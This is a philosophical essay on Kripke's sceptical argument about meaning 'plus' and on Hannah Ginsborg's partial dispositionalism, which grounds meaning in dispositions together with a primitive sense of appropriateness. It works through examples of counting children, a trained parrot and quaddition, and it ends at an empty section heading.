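# Partial dispositionalism and primitive normativity in rule-following

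## Kripke's question about "plus" and the two usual answers

Partial dispositionalism is a philosophical account of what it is to mean something by a word. Hannah Ginsborg proposed it in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011) as a reply to a sceptical argument about meaning. On her view, a speaker means addition by "plus" if she tends to answer "plus" questions with sums and takes each answer to fit her earlier uses of the word, without deriving that fit from a rule. Ginsborg calls this kind of fit primitive normativity.

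In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, the American philosopher Saul Kripke (1982) drew that argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's late remarks on following a rule. He described it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", not as a faithful report of Wittgenstein or as something he himself believed. Commentators therefore often attribute it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein", or "Kripkenstein", as if he were a third person. Scholars still dispute how much of the argument is in Wittgenstein, but it has long been discussed in its own right.

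### The quaddition hypothesis

Suppose that you have never added any number as large as 57. (Everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so for each of us there is some such limit, and 57 is a conveniently small one.) Somebody asks you, "What is 68 plus 57?" You work it out and answer "125". At this point a sceptic tells you that you should have said "5". He has no complaint about your arithmetic. His suggestion is that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quaddition, for which Kripke uses the sign ⊕:

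x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

You have answered "5" to "2 plus 3" and "12" to "7 plus 5". These are the sums, and they are also the "quums", the results of quadding. Addition and quaddition differ only when one of the numbers being combined is 57 or more, and you have never calculated with numbers that large. So your past answers fit the hypothesis that you meant quaddition exactly as well as the hypothesis that you meant addition. If you did mean quaddition, you ought to say "5" now in order to go on using "plus" as you used it before.

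The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but he questions whether "plus", as you used it, stood for the function that gives 125 for these numbers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* calls the first issue correctness in the arithmetical sense and the second correctness in the meta-linguistic sense.

The natural objection that you learned "plus" as a procedure, not from a list of examples, faces the same problem. Suppose you learned to count out one heap of marbles, count out another, push them together and count them all. You have used the word "count" only finitely often, so perhaps you meant "quount", an operation that agrees with counting on every heap you have dealt with so far but differs on others. Any further rule you use to fix the meaning of "count" can be reinterpreted in the same way.

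The same problem arises outside arithmetic. In an example from Kripke that Reiland (2024) also uses in *Rule‐Following II*, a "tabair" is any table away from the foot of the Eiffel Tower or any chair at its foot. If someone has never applied "table" to anything there, their past use of the word fits both tables and tabairs.

Kripke admits that the quaddition hypothesis is "absolutely wild". But it is logically possible, and he infers that if it is false, some fact about you must make it false. In the rest of the argument, he looks for that fact.

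### Two challenges, and a conclusion about facts

Kripke says the sceptic's challenge takes two forms. The first is to find any fact that you meant addition and not quaddition. The second is to give a reason for your confidence that you should now answer "125" and not "5". He requires that any fact that shows you meant addition also show how you are justified in answering "125". Otherwise your answer is, in his phrase, an "unjustified leap in the dark".

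Kripke also assumes that you must establish that you meant addition before you can claim that you should say "125". He writes that he is confident he should say "125" because "I am confident that this answer also accords with what I meant". On this view, a sceptic who undermines the claim about meaning also undermines the claim about what to say. The order looks inevitable because Kripke treats according with past usage and according with past meaning as the same thing. Ginsborg reports that, to the best of her knowledge, none of his critics had challenged the assumption before her. Her own answer to the sceptic starts by rejecting it.

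Kripke's sceptic argues that there is no fact about whether you meant addition or quaddition by "plus", which is a stronger conclusion than that you cannot know which you meant. Descartes's doubt was about knowledge. He worried that he could not prove he was awake, and so could not know that he was sitting by the fire, but whether he was by the fire did not depend on what he could prove. Kripke's sceptic lets you remember everything you ever said or did with "plus" and inspect your whole mind without error. He claims that even "an omniscient being, with access to all available facts" would find nothing there to separate the addition hypothesis from the quaddition hypothesis. Facts about what someone meant, if there are any, ought to lie somewhere in that material. If an omniscient being would not find such a fact there, then it does not exist, and better evidence would not help.

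A 2024 chapter, *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion. If I mean addition by "+", then some fact about my mental life, my behavioural dispositions or my social history constitutes my meaning it. No such fact constitutes my meaning it. So I do not mean addition by "+". Knowledge and justification appear in neither premise, and the chapter treats Kripke's talk of them as a way of presenting the argument, not as part of it. Ginsborg disputes this reading.

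The sceptic begins with what you meant in the past because he has to share a language with you to state his case. But if nothing about you then made it true that you meant addition, nothing about you now makes it true that you mean it, and the same goes for every other speaker and every other word. "The entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air", as Kripke puts it. He calls this outcome intolerable. He responds, on Wittgenstein's behalf, by giving up the search for a fact and describing instead the conditions under which members of a community may say of one another that they mean addition.

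Philosophers who want to defend facts about meaning have to find the fact that the sceptic says is missing. Kripke argues mostly by elimination, so his argument depends on how well he rules out each candidate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten, among them mental images, a special feeling that goes with meaning something, the workings of a calculating machine, and the greater simplicity of addition as a hypothesis. Some are easy to dismiss. Simplicity, for instance, might help an outsider guess what you meant from your answers, but you do not find out what you mean by forming the best theory of your own past behaviour. Most defenders have chosen one of two candidates.

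### Meaning as a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Reductive dispositionalism is the view that meaning something by a word is nothing more than being disposed to use it in certain ways. On this view, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer with the sum, and to mean quaddition is to be disposed to answer with the quum.

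Dispositionalism is attractive because your dispositions cover sums you have never been asked to do. Nobody had asked you for 68 plus 57, but it was already true that you would have said "125" if they had. Such dispositions seem to be enough to tell an adder from a quadder. We can also describe them without mentioning meaning, so if the view worked, it would explain meaning in terms of something else. Much depends on whether it works, because two of the most popular families of theory about the content of thought count as dispositionalism in this broad sense, according to Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu, who follow Paul Boghossian here (*Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022).

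Kripke raises three objections. One is that "not only my actual performance, but also the totality of my dispositions, is finite". Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can therefore redefine quaddition so that it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for you to have a disposition to add them, and yields 5 for all other pairs. Your dispositions then fit both functions, just as your past answers did in the original story, so adding dispositions to the facts still doesn't settle which function you meant.

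He also points out that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers "28" to "19 plus 19". We want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if her dispositions determine which function she means, she means a peculiar function on which 19 and 19 make 28, and her answer is right. The dispositionalist would like to set such answers aside as errors, but to do that he must already know which function she means, which is what he promised to explain.

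Defenders have replied to both objections by appealing to what a speaker would say in ideal conditions, much as salt counts as soluble even though it won't dissolve in water already saturated with salt. Kripke's remaining objection would stand even if those replies succeeded, and he thinks almost all the objections to the dispositional account ultimately reduce to it. If a speaker were disposed to give the sum for every pair of numbers, however large, and never slipped, we could predict that she would answer "125" when asked for 68 plus 57. But the sceptic had asked why she *should* give that answer, and Kripke writes, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive."

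Ginsborg agrees, and she uses the salt example to show why appealing to ideal conditions does not help. When a pinch of salt fails to dissolve, we say only that it is not manifesting its disposition, not that it has failed to do as it ought. Specifying the conditions more carefully still only describes what a thing will do under them.

As Reiland puts the objection, a speaker's tendency to say "125" neither guides her towards that answer nor makes it rational from her own point of view, whereas her understanding of "plus" presumably does both. He finds the objection convincing for the meanings of words, and observes that most recent dispositionalists now ask instead how thoughts and perceptions get their content, which doesn't require anyone to be guided by anything.

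Philosophers disagree about how much weight the normative objection carries. Boghossian thinks the problem of mistakes is much more important, and several others deny that meaning involves any "ought" beyond the difference between correct and incorrect uses. If they are right, much of the case against dispositionalism rests on the problems of finitude and error.

### Meaning as basic

The other popular answer is non-reductionism, the view that facts about meaning are basic and cannot be explained by facts that do not already involve meaning. Kripke considers a version on which meaning addition by "plus" is "simply a primitive state", unlike a sensation or a disposition.

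Two of its best-known defenders came to it through Wittgenstein. Barry Stroud held that we cannot explain meaning "from outside", that is, without assuming that the people whose understanding we are explaining already understand something. John McDowell borrows Wittgenstein's image of bedrock to argue that facts about meaning do not rest on a deeper layer of behaviour and accompanying feelings. He also argues that the sceptic starts by assuming that whatever is in your mind needs an interpretation before it can sort right answers from wrong ones. The retreat from "plus" to "count" to some further rule depends on that assumption.

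The view answers Kripke's objections to dispositions with almost no further argument. The fact that you meant addition doesn't have to be constructed from a finite set of responses. A mistake is an answer that doesn't accord with what you meant. Meaning addition already settles which answers accord with it, so it also settles what you ought to say to "68 plus 57".

Kripke says this move may be "irrefutable" but is "desperate", because it leaves the nature of the state "completely mysterious". One mystery is how a state of a finite mind could settle the answers to infinitely many addition problems, when you have considered hardly any of them. Another is how you know that you are in this state, since you are fairly certain that you mean addition by "plus" but no particular feeling comes with meaning it.

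As it stands, the charge of mystery is not very strong, because anything basic lacks an explanation in other terms. Colin McGinn and others have accused Kripke of assuming, without argument, that meaning must be reducible. Boghossian thinks Kripke would need to show that irreducible facts of meaning are positively objectionable, and that he never does.

Crispin Wright's version of the worry is more specific and harder to dismiss. He observes that states such as meaning and intending are like dispositions in that they have to fit an open-ended range of future behaviour. The 2024 chapter *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* explains this with Wright's comparison to courage. If you run at the first sight of the enemy, and nothing else accounts for your running, then it was false at the start of the war that you were brave. In the same way, if you begin confidently answering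 "5" once the numbers pass some threshold, that counts against your ever having meant addition. So does continuing a series by twos up to 1,000 and then writing 1,004, 1,008, 1,012.

The puzzle is worse for meaning than for courage, because we ordinarily take people's word for what they mean but give little weight to their untested opinions of their own courage. So you must be able to know immediately, without evidence, that you mean addition, even though your later conduct can show that you never did.

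The non-reductionist can reply that it is simply in the nature of meaning addition to produce answers like "125". This is consistent, but it restates the connection between meaning and behaviour without explaining it. Boghossian raises a related difficulty about causation. What you mean by "plus" helps cause you to say "125", and it is unclear how a fact independent of all the facts about your dispositions could do that.

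According to Ginsborg, the dispositionalist can explain why someone who means addition will generally answer with the sum, but not why they ought to. The non-reductionist accepts the "ought" but can't explain why it is so closely tied to what the person will in fact do. Ginsborg wants one account that supplies both. She agrees with the dispositionalist that facts about meaning rest on something more basic, but she thinks this more basic thing is itself normative. She therefore needs an "ought" that applies to a person's answer before anyone has settled what they meant, which Kripke's ordering of the two challenges rules out.

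## Finding a response appropriate without following a rule

Kripke's sceptic asks whether "125" accords with your past usage, intentions or meaning, which Kripke treats as interchangeable. Ginsborg (2020), in *Going on as one ought*, argues that the sceptic is really questioning whether it accords with your past usage.

You and the sceptic agree about your past use of "plus", which is the finite list of answers you gave to earlier "plus" questions, but disagree about what you meant by those answers. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, Ginsborg claims that, given the list alone, there is a sense in which you ought to answer "125" to "68 plus 57", whatever you meant by your earlier answers, and even if you meant nothing by them. This "ought" is conditional on your particular history of answers and doesn't concern what anyone should say regardless of history.

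If Ginsborg is right, your confidence that you should say "125" never rested on a view about what you meant, so the sceptic's doubts about what you meant don't undermine it. You can therefore dismiss his second challenge, the demand for a reason, before answering his first, the demand for a fact. This does not yet show that you meant addition. Ginsborg argues for that separately, building a fact about meaning out of this "ought" and a disposition.

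Ginsborg defines primitive normativity "very roughly" as normativity that "does not depend on conformity to an antecedently recognized rule". In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, she later gave two reasons for the word "primitive", which are that we cannot analyse this normativity as a relation between behaviour and a rule, and that we can credit a sense of it to people who have not yet mastered a language. Because the definition is negative, it leaves a lot open, and most of the content comes from examples. The main ones are about children, because an adult who counts by twos usually knows the rule, which makes it hard to tell whether her confidence comes from it.

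### A child counting by twos

Imagine a child who can recite the numerals well into the hundreds and has just learned to count by twos. After "40", she says "42" without hesitating. We ask her why she said "42" and whether she should have said "43" instead.

The reply she can give depends on how she learned to count by twos. Suppose she could already do simple sums, and her teacher introduced counting by twos as a series of addition problems, asking her to add two to 2, then to 4, then to 6. She can then explain that she was adding two, and that 40 and two make 42. She may not use the word "rule", but she is justifying her answer by a rule she had already adopted.

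She may instead have learned by copying other people, as children do when they learn to count by ones. They memorise the number words up to 19, then the decades, and at some point they can carry on past what they have memorised, without first being taught to "add one to the previous number". A child could learn "2, 4, 6, 8" in the same way and then say "42" after "40" without ever having heard the two together. She might not be able to answer or even understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?", and she might have no idea what saying "42" after "40" has in common with saying "40" after "38".

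Ginsborg thinks this child could still be surprised and puzzled by our suggestion of "43". She might insist that 42 "came next", or "belonged" after 40, or "fit" what she had been doing, with as much conviction as the child who can cite the rule. At face value, she is making a claim about what she ought to say, given what she has already said. The claim depends on facts about the context, since "42" would not have fitted if she had been counting by fives. But she takes 42 to fit the numbers before it without inferring a rule from those facts and then deriving "42" from the rule.

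Ginsborg adds an example with Cuisenaire rods, wooden rods whose lengths stand for the numbers one to ten. A child who has laid out the two-, four-, six- and eight-unit rods may be sure that the ten-unit rod comes next, and that another child who reaches for the nine is going on "wrong". She may be sure of this without having grasped that each rod is two units longer than the last.

The children in Ginsborg's example are imagined. She cites research on how children acquire number words, but she relies on our finding it plausible that a child would feel as she describes when we suggest "43". The child's surprise alone shows little, since she would also be surprised if a lamp failed to come on when she pressed the switch. The child's words "belonged" and "fit" are better evidence because they are about the number rather than what she expected to happen.

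On Ginsborg's view, adults have this attitude too. Someone who counts by twos and thinks of herself as adding two can also find that "42" fits the preceding numbers, and this doesn't depend on whether she was adding two or following some variant like quaddition. Ginsborg wants you to take the same attitude in Kripke's story, where your "125" fits your earlier answers to "plus" questions as the child's "42" fits the numerals up to "40". Whether anything justifies the claim that an answer fits is a separate question.

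### Green objects and a trained parrot

A child who has not yet mastered the word "green" is sorting objects by following an adult's example. She puts the green spoon in the box with the other green things and leaves the blue spoon out. She plausibly does this with a sense that the green spoon belongs in the box. She can't get that sense from the rule "put all the green things in this box", because she would already need the concept green to grasp that rule. The same is true when she says "green" on seeing a green thing, or points to one when her teacher says "green". She can take pointing to be the appropriate response to the teacher's word without knowing any rule for using the word.

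A parrot can also be trained to say "green" when, and only when, someone shows it a green thing. Ginsborg separates two factors in this ability, the training and the parrot's innate tendency to extend that training in one way and not another. The training explains why the parrot says "green" and not "grün", and why it pecks at the green thing and doesn't step on it. The tendency explains how the parrot goes on afterwards. Suppose that every object in the training was green, opaque and inedible. A typical parrot will go on to say "green" to a translucent green cup and to a green apple, although its training fitted a narrower use equally well. Ginsborg calls this tendency a second-order disposition, because it is a disposition to acquire certain dispositions from a given course of training.

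Children have tendencies of this kind too. Training explains why a child recites numbers at all, and why she starts on "2, 4, 6, 8" when she hears "add two". But she says "42" and not "43" after "40" because of her nature. We can imagine an abnormal child to whom "43" comes naturally, or one who uses "green" as we do except that she applies it to blue spoons and not to green ones. Ginsborg thinks no amount of training would get a normal child to do these things unless someone told her explicitly what to say after "40" or how to talk about spoons.

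The same naturalistic explanation covers what the child and the parrot do, but the child also takes "42", or "green", to be the appropriate thing to say. Ginsborg (2012), in *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*, draws a parallel contrast using Wittgenstein's example of a builder and his assistant. When the builder calls "Slab!", the assistant brings a slab, and when the assistant lifts a tarpaulin and finds a slab, he says "Slab". Under hypnosis, he would do exactly the same things and might even feel compelled to do them. But feeling compelled to say a word is different from finding it fitting, and the hypnotized assistant responds blindly, without meaning slab by "slab".

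Ginsborg denies that the child says "42" because she finds it appropriate. The child's natural tendency is enough to explain why she says it, and an animal with no sense of appropriateness could share that tendency. The child takes "42" to be appropriate because her nature leads her to continue with it. This is an unusual view of a normative attitude, since we ordinarily think that people do things partly because they think they ought to. But if the child had to judge that 42 was appropriate before she said it, we would want to know how she picked out 42, and the obvious answer would be that she consulted a rule.

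But this makes it hard to say what difference the attitude makes. Ginsborg insists that it makes a difference to the child's behaviour, but she describes that difference metaphorically, saying that the child does not respond "blindly" and "sees" her utterance as fitting. The difference can't be in which number the child says. It might show up afterwards, when somebody suggests "43" and the child objects, though a trainer could presumably get a parrot to squawk at "43" too.

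### Five features of the attitude

Ginsborg's descriptions of the children give the attitude five features, though she does not list them herself. Anything that lacks one of them is not the attitude she has in mind.

- The attitude concerns the subject's own response in its context. The child takes her "42" to be appropriate after the numerals she has just recited, not in general.
- It has normative content. The child takes "42" to be what she ought to say, which is more than expecting to say it, wanting to say it or enjoying it.
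- It rests on no recognised rule. Even if some rule does fit what she is doing, and even if she knows that rule, her sense that "42" fits doesn't derive from it.
- It belongs to the child herself and not to some mechanism inside her. She can voice it, or at least act on it, when someone challenges her.
- It accompanies the response without producing it. Her natural tendencies and her training account for the "42".

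### Other descriptions of the same child

Perhaps the counting child's apparent sense of appropriateness is only a bundle of feelings, such as pleasure at the prospect of an adult's approval. She would then differ from the parrot only in having a more refined psychology. Such pleasure has no normative content, since a child can look forward to a smile without having any view about whether 42 belongs after 40.

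We could describe the child more generously, as someone who already knows the rule. She recognises that she has been adding two and that 40 and two make 42, but she can't put this into words. On this view, her sense that "42" fits is real and comes from the rule. In the case as Ginsborg sets it up, we would then have to credit the child with a silent answer to "What is 40 plus 2?", a question she may not understand.

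Ginsborg concedes that she cannot definitively rule out either description. She prefers her own mainly because it promises an answer to Kripke's sceptic, whereas the first description leads back to reductive dispositionalism and the second to non-reductionism. She also argues that neither can explain how sorting and counting help a child to acquire concepts. An opponent who has another answer to the sceptic will not find the first reason very persuasive, so the examples alone establish that the idea of primitive normativity is coherent enough to be a third option, but not that primitive normativity exists.

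On her account of meaning and rules, a child who reliably counts by twos does grasp the add-two rule, but grasps it in virtue of the child's disposition and sense of appropriateness. The generous description reverses this order, explaining the disposition and sense of appropriateness by the child's grasp of the rule.

Psychologists and linguists often use "rule" in a different sense. For Chomsky, as Ginsborg explains, to grasp a grammatical rule is to have a mind or brain with a structure that enables one to produce and understand a certain range of sentences. Such a rule is subpersonal, meaning that the person's cognitive system has access to it but the person does not. Ginsborg grants that the child's head contains a representation of the add-two rule. Perhaps the parrot's head contains something similar, and reinforcement works by building such mechanisms. The representation could help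 explain why the child says "42", but it couldn't be her basis for taking "42" to be appropriate, because she has no access to it and so can't recognise that "42" accords with it.

The American philosopher David Lewis gave a simpler answer to Kripke's puzzle. Adding, he said, means going on in the same way as before when the numbers get big, and quadding means doing something different. He thought this naive solution was the correct one. Applied to the child, it suggests that she finds "42" appropriate because she notices that she is doing the same thing as before.

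Ginsborg objects to Lewis that noticing a similarity isn't enough for finding a response appropriate. A child who carries on counting by twos after her mother has told her to stop is going on in the same way, but it isn't the appropriate thing to do. To get from "this is the same" to "this is appropriate", the child would have to grasp a rule like "do the same as before". The sceptic can then say that by "same" the child meant "quame", where doing the quame after "40" requires saying "43". Some philosophers would also object that things are the same only in some respect, so the child must have a respect such as "adding two" in mind. Ginsborg doesn't use this objection because she allows a response to be appropriate without being appropriate in some specified respect, and so thinks she should allow Lewis a "primitive similarity" too.

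One could try the same trick on Ginsborg by suggesting that the child meant "quappropriate" by "appropriate". Ginsborg replies that the child never gave herself the instruction "go on appropriately" and is not now trying to obey it, so what she used to mean by "appropriate" is irrelevant to whether "42" fits. I think this answers the objection, but only as a question about what the child meant in the past.

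A further question is what gives the person's present thought "this is appropriate" its content. Ginsborg answers it by treating the concept of appropriateness as a special case.

Ginsborg returned to Lewis's suggestion at greater length in 2020. Wittgenstein imagines someone writing out the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 from the formula 2x − 1 and wondering whether he is always doing the same thing or something different each time. Ginsborg takes this to show that a person can know what comes next while doubting whether it counts as "the same". She also points out that children have to learn the word "same", through exercises such as fetching things of the same colour or continuing a pattern of dots. To make progress with these, they must already be able to recognise a particular step as fitting. Unlike someone who has the concept, a child who is still acquiring it can't justify "1,002" by saying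 that it is the same as before.

Adrian Haddock worried that this argument proves too much. If the child has to learn "same" by going on from examples, presumably she has to learn "correct" that way too, and a regress begins. Ginsborg replies that "right" and "no" work differently from "same" and "red". Teachers use them to encourage or restrain a child, who picks them up through the tone of voice and gestures that accompany them. She doesn't have to learn what the tone and gestures mean, any more than she has to learn to look where a finger points.

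### Why "not appropriate" does not mean "mistaken"

A response that is not primitively appropriate may be a mistake, but it may also be something nobody would assess at all. If the child coughs after "40", the cough is neither the appropriate continuation nor a wrong one. Primitive appropriateness differs in this way from most kinds of correctness, where whatever is not correct is incorrect.

Suppose a second child says "43" after "40". The first child, who takes "42" to be appropriate, has to deny that "43" is. But Ginsborg argues that the first child doesn't have to think the second has made a mistake, since for all she knows he is saying a word at random. To think he has made one, she must suppose something more, for example that he is following the add-two rule, or that he too is disposed to regard "42" as appropriate.

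The distinction keeps the theory from being circular. Ginsborg holds that we can call uses of a word correct or incorrect only if the word means something. She also wants to explain what it is for a word to mean something by appealing to the speaker's sense of what is appropriate. If "appropriate" contained the idea of avoiding error, she would be explaining meaning by something that presupposes meaning.

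A response can even be correct without being appropriate. Suppose the sceptic's hypothesis is true of you now, and you mean quaddition by "plus" without realising it. Somebody asks you for 68 plus 57 and you say "5". Your answer is correct given what you mean, and "125" would have been a mistake. But all your earlier "plus" questions involved numbers below 57, and Ginsborg maintains that, in the light of your answers to them, "125" is still the appropriate response. On her view, you are mistaken in taking "5" to be appropriate.

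Ginsborg's vocabulary is not always this careful. In 2012 she spoke of a kind of correctness that contrasts with the mere absence of correctness, which is the same idea in other words. In 2020, though, she describes Wittgenstein's pupil, who writes 1,004 after 1,000, as "going wrong" in a primitive sense, because he fails to accord with what he did before. The child with the rods also thinks that her neighbour is going on "wrong". One can read "wrong" here as meaning only "not fitting". But the argument against circularity works only if a child's sense of what fits is clearly separate from a sense that others are making mistakes, and whether this is true of real children is an open question.

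### Kant on beauty and Wittgenstein on going on

Ginsborg took the idea from Immanuel Kant's account of beauty in the *Critique of Judgment*. According to Kant, when you find an object beautiful, you think everyone ought to respond to it as you do. Yet this demand for agreement does not "rest on any concept". You don't base it on a criterion that the object satisfies, and you couldn't prove it to a doubter by citing one. In Ginsborg's terms, the judgment of beauty is a claim to primitive normativity.

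Kant's account of beauty is relevant to arithmetic because he thought that beauty revealed something about judgment in general. He takes judgment to be the capacity to bring particular things under rules or concepts. In his earlier *Critique of Pure Reason*, the understanding already has the concepts and judgment merely applies them. In the later book, judgment can also operate where no concept is available beforehand. Ginsborg reads him as holding that we could not come to grasp rules or concepts unless we could first take our responses to particular cases to be as they ought to be. The parallel with arithmetic is not exact. A person who judges something beautiful demands that everyone agree, whereas the child's claim is in the first place about her own "42". The child will also probably learn the rule for adding two one day, but there is no such rule for a person who admires a painting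 to learn.

By 2020 Ginsborg was finding the same idea in Wittgenstein. Kripke and Wright think that Wittgenstein's example of the pupil threatens our ordinary notion of following a rule, while McDowell thinks that it leaves the notion intact. According to Ginsborg, all three assume that a pupil could recognise "1,002" as the right continuation only by recognising that it accords with a rule he has grasped. She replies that earlier in the book the pupil copied the numerals 0 to 9 while his teacher guided his hand, and then learned to continue the series of natural numbers. Nobody had yet introduced him to the sign "+1", so he can't have been applying his understanding of it. Ginsborg also notes that when he writes 1,004, his teachers tell him to look at how he began the series, not to think about what "+2" means.

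Wittgenstein's simpler examples include someone continuing a row of dots and dashes, and someone clapping whenever another person claps. We might teach the clapping game to a baby, who has no concept of clapping, let alone a rule about it. Ginsborg suggests that even the baby recognises her clap, "in some sense", as the thing to do. This is Ginsborg's weakest case. The counting child can protest that 42 "belongs" after 40, but it is hard to see what a baby does that would show she finds her clap appropriate and isn't just enjoying the game.

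Rump, in *Husserlian Phenomenology, Rule-following, and Primitive Normativity*, agrees with Ginsborg that normativity starts in judgments more basic than language. He draws on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, to argue that this basic level already involves meaning, of a kind found in perception and not only in words or concepts. Even if he is right, this level may be enough for Ginsborg's purpose, which is to explain how words and the concepts that go with them become possible, since it is still more basic than both.

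People respond to a pointing hand by looking from the wrist towards the fingertip, and Ginsborg thinks that they see this as the appropriate response, although nobody had to teach them. An arbitrary sign such as "red" has no such natural response. A child learning the word has to continue a sequence in which, over months and with many interruptions, people have said "red" and pointed to or fetched red things. Each time she meets a new red object, she has to find "red" appropriate in light of that sequence, and this is how she comes to have a rule for the word.

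## Meaning as a disposition joined to a sense of appropriateness

A child who reliably says "red" when she sees red things, and finds the word fitting each time, already means something by it on Ginsborg's view. She gives the same account of "plus" in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*. A speaker means addition by "plus" if:

1. she is disposed to answer "plus" questions with the sum, and
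2. in giving each answer, she takes it to be primitively appropriate in light of her previous uses of "plus".

Condition 1 is what a reductive dispositionalist would say. Ginsborg adds condition 2 as a proviso that applies to each answer separately. The speaker is disposed to answer "125" to "68 plus 57" and "126" to "68 plus 58", and in each case to take that answer as the fitting one. She doesn't have to think of it as the sum. "Sum" is our word for what her answers have in common, and if she needed the idea of a sum to find "125" fitting, the account would presuppose the understanding it is meant to explain.

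Ginsborg does not use the name "partial dispositionalism" in this paper. She presents the account as a modification of the dispositional view and calls it "partially reductive". It is only partly reductive because it leaves the attitude in condition 2 unexplained. Whether she can leave it unexplained is disputed, and Miller (2019), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, argues that her view threatens to collapse into one of the two positions it is meant to avoid.

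The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Ginsborg's view with that of the philosopher Robert Brandom, who also explains meaning by norms he takes to be more basic than meaning. Brandom's norms are social and come from speakers treating one another as committed or entitled to say further things, whereas Ginsborg's are natural. On her view, the child can find "42" fitting after "40" without anyone holding her to anything.

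### How a slip becomes a mistake

If "plus" means something, some answers to "plus" questions are correct and others are mistaken. The account has to explain this difference without presupposing it.

We can sort a speaker's answers into those that give the sum and those that don't, even if "plus" means nothing to anyone. This only describes the answers, as sorting them into odd and even numbers would. If she has a disposition to give the sum, we can also sort her answers by whether they manifest it. But salt doesn't make a mistake when it fails to dissolve, and nothing described so far makes it a mistake when the speaker fails to give the sum.

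Suppose that she also has the attitude in condition 2. Someone asks her for 68 plus 57. She adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes down the 5, forgets to carry the 1, and says "115". She has not given the sum or done what she was disposed to do. She has also failed to do what she was disposed to *regard as appropriate*, and a sample of salt cannot fail in that way. Ginsborg claims that this "is sufficient to give content to the idea that you made a mistake". If nothing had interfered and she had said "125", she would have done what she was disposed to regard as appropriate, and we could call her answer correct.

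When the speaker says "115", she probably has no sense that anything is wrong, and she may well find the answer fitting. If correctness depended on what seemed fitting at the time, every confident answer would be correct. Ginsborg avoids this by appealing to what the speaker is "disposed to regard" as appropriate, meaning what she would regard as appropriate if nothing interfered with her disposition. But then the disposition alone settles that the right answer was "125", and the attitude only explains why "115" is a mistake and not just a deviation. So if a disposition cannot settle which answers are errors, as Kripke argued, this is a problem for Ginsborg too. In the 2011 paper she assumes that his objections about mistakes and about very large numbers can be answered.

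On that assumption, the account also partly explains how a finite mind can mean something with infinitely many consequences. Someone who means addition should, it seems, represent all the right answers as right, and she can't think of them all. But she can be disposed to regard each one as right when its question comes up.

Ginsborg answers Kripke's first challenge with the fact that you were disposed to give the sum and not the quum, and to take yourself, in giving it, to be doing as you ought in the primitive sense. She thinks this fact also bears on what you should say now, as Kripke required, because if you now say "5", you fail to give the answer you were then disposed to regard as appropriate. "5" is therefore incorrect relative to what you meant.

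### When the correct answer is not the fitting one

For an ordinary adder, the answer that is correct by what she means is also the one that fits her past uses. The two come apart for someone who means quaddition by "plus" without realising it. If every earlier question involved numbers below 57, the four cases look like this:

| What the speaker means by "plus" | Answer to "68 plus 57" | Correct by what she means? | Primitively appropriate to her past uses? |
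|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 125 | Yes | Yes |
| Addition | 115 | No | No |
| Quaddition | 5 | Yes | No |
| Quaddition | 125 | No | Yes |

One might object that "5" must be the appropriate answer for the quadder, since "68 plus 57 is 5" is true in her idiolect, the version of English that she alone speaks. Ginsborg replies that this follows only if people ought to say what is true in their idiolects. A sentence's truth doesn't by itself create that obligation, so we need a further principle, such as a moral rule against lying. Even if we accept such a principle, the "ought" that comes from it is different from the one that comes from past use, and Ginsborg thinks it is less fundamental.

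The quadder in this story wrongly takes "5" to be appropriate, yet she still means quaddition. So the two-part analysis requires only that a speaker *take* her answers to be appropriate, whether or not they are. Ginsborg needs the stronger claim, that "125" really is the appropriate answer, only to dismiss the sceptic's second challenge. A philosopher who doubted that past uses call for any particular continuation could still accept the analysis of meaning, but would have to say that speakers who find their answers fitting are under some kind of illusion.

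### Is the account circular?

Ginsborg insists that "not appropriate" does not mean "mistaken", because the account would be circular if the attitude in condition 2 already contained the idea of error.

In this explanation, human nature and training give the child a disposition, and as she acts on it, she finds her responses fitting. Because she has both the disposition and this attitude, she means something by the word. Because she means something by it, we can call her uses correct or mistaken. No step relies on a later one, provided that the child's sense of fit is as undemanding as Ginsborg says.

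The last step has a gap. Suppose a speaker who means addition hears "68 plus 57" and coughs. She has not done what she was disposed to regard as appropriate, so by the test that made "115" a mistake, her cough is also a mistake, even though coughing is not a way of getting a sum wrong. The natural repair is to apply the test only to the kind of response she was trained to give to "plus" questions, namely number words spoken in reply. We can describe those as sounds made in certain circumstances, without saying what they mean, so the repair does not reintroduce the circularity. Ginsborg does not state this restriction, but her account needs something like it.

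Another charge of circularity concerns rules. On Ginsborg's view, a child who reliably counts by twos and finds each step appropriate thereby grasps the add-two rule. Boghossian holds that following a rule in the ordinary sense requires intentionally trying to conform to it. Ginsborg requires less than this, but more than behaviour that happens to match the rule. It follows that whenever a competent child takes "42" to be appropriate, she is applying the add-two rule, and presumably recognises that it applies. One might then object that her sense of appropriateness depends on the rule and so is not primitive.

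Ginsborg answers that in every reductive explanation, the explaining facts guarantee what they explain. If the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its moving molecules, then a certain average energy guarantees a certain temperature, but nobody infers that the molecules move because of the temperature. In the same way, the child's grasp of the rule can consist in her sense of fit even if that sense guarantees the grasp. Ginsborg also doubts that a sense of fit always comes with grasp of a rule. A child who is still unreliable at counting by twos can find some of her steps fitting before she has grasped any rule, and judgments of beauty involve a sense of fit without any rule.

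### Stipulated signs and speakers who calculate

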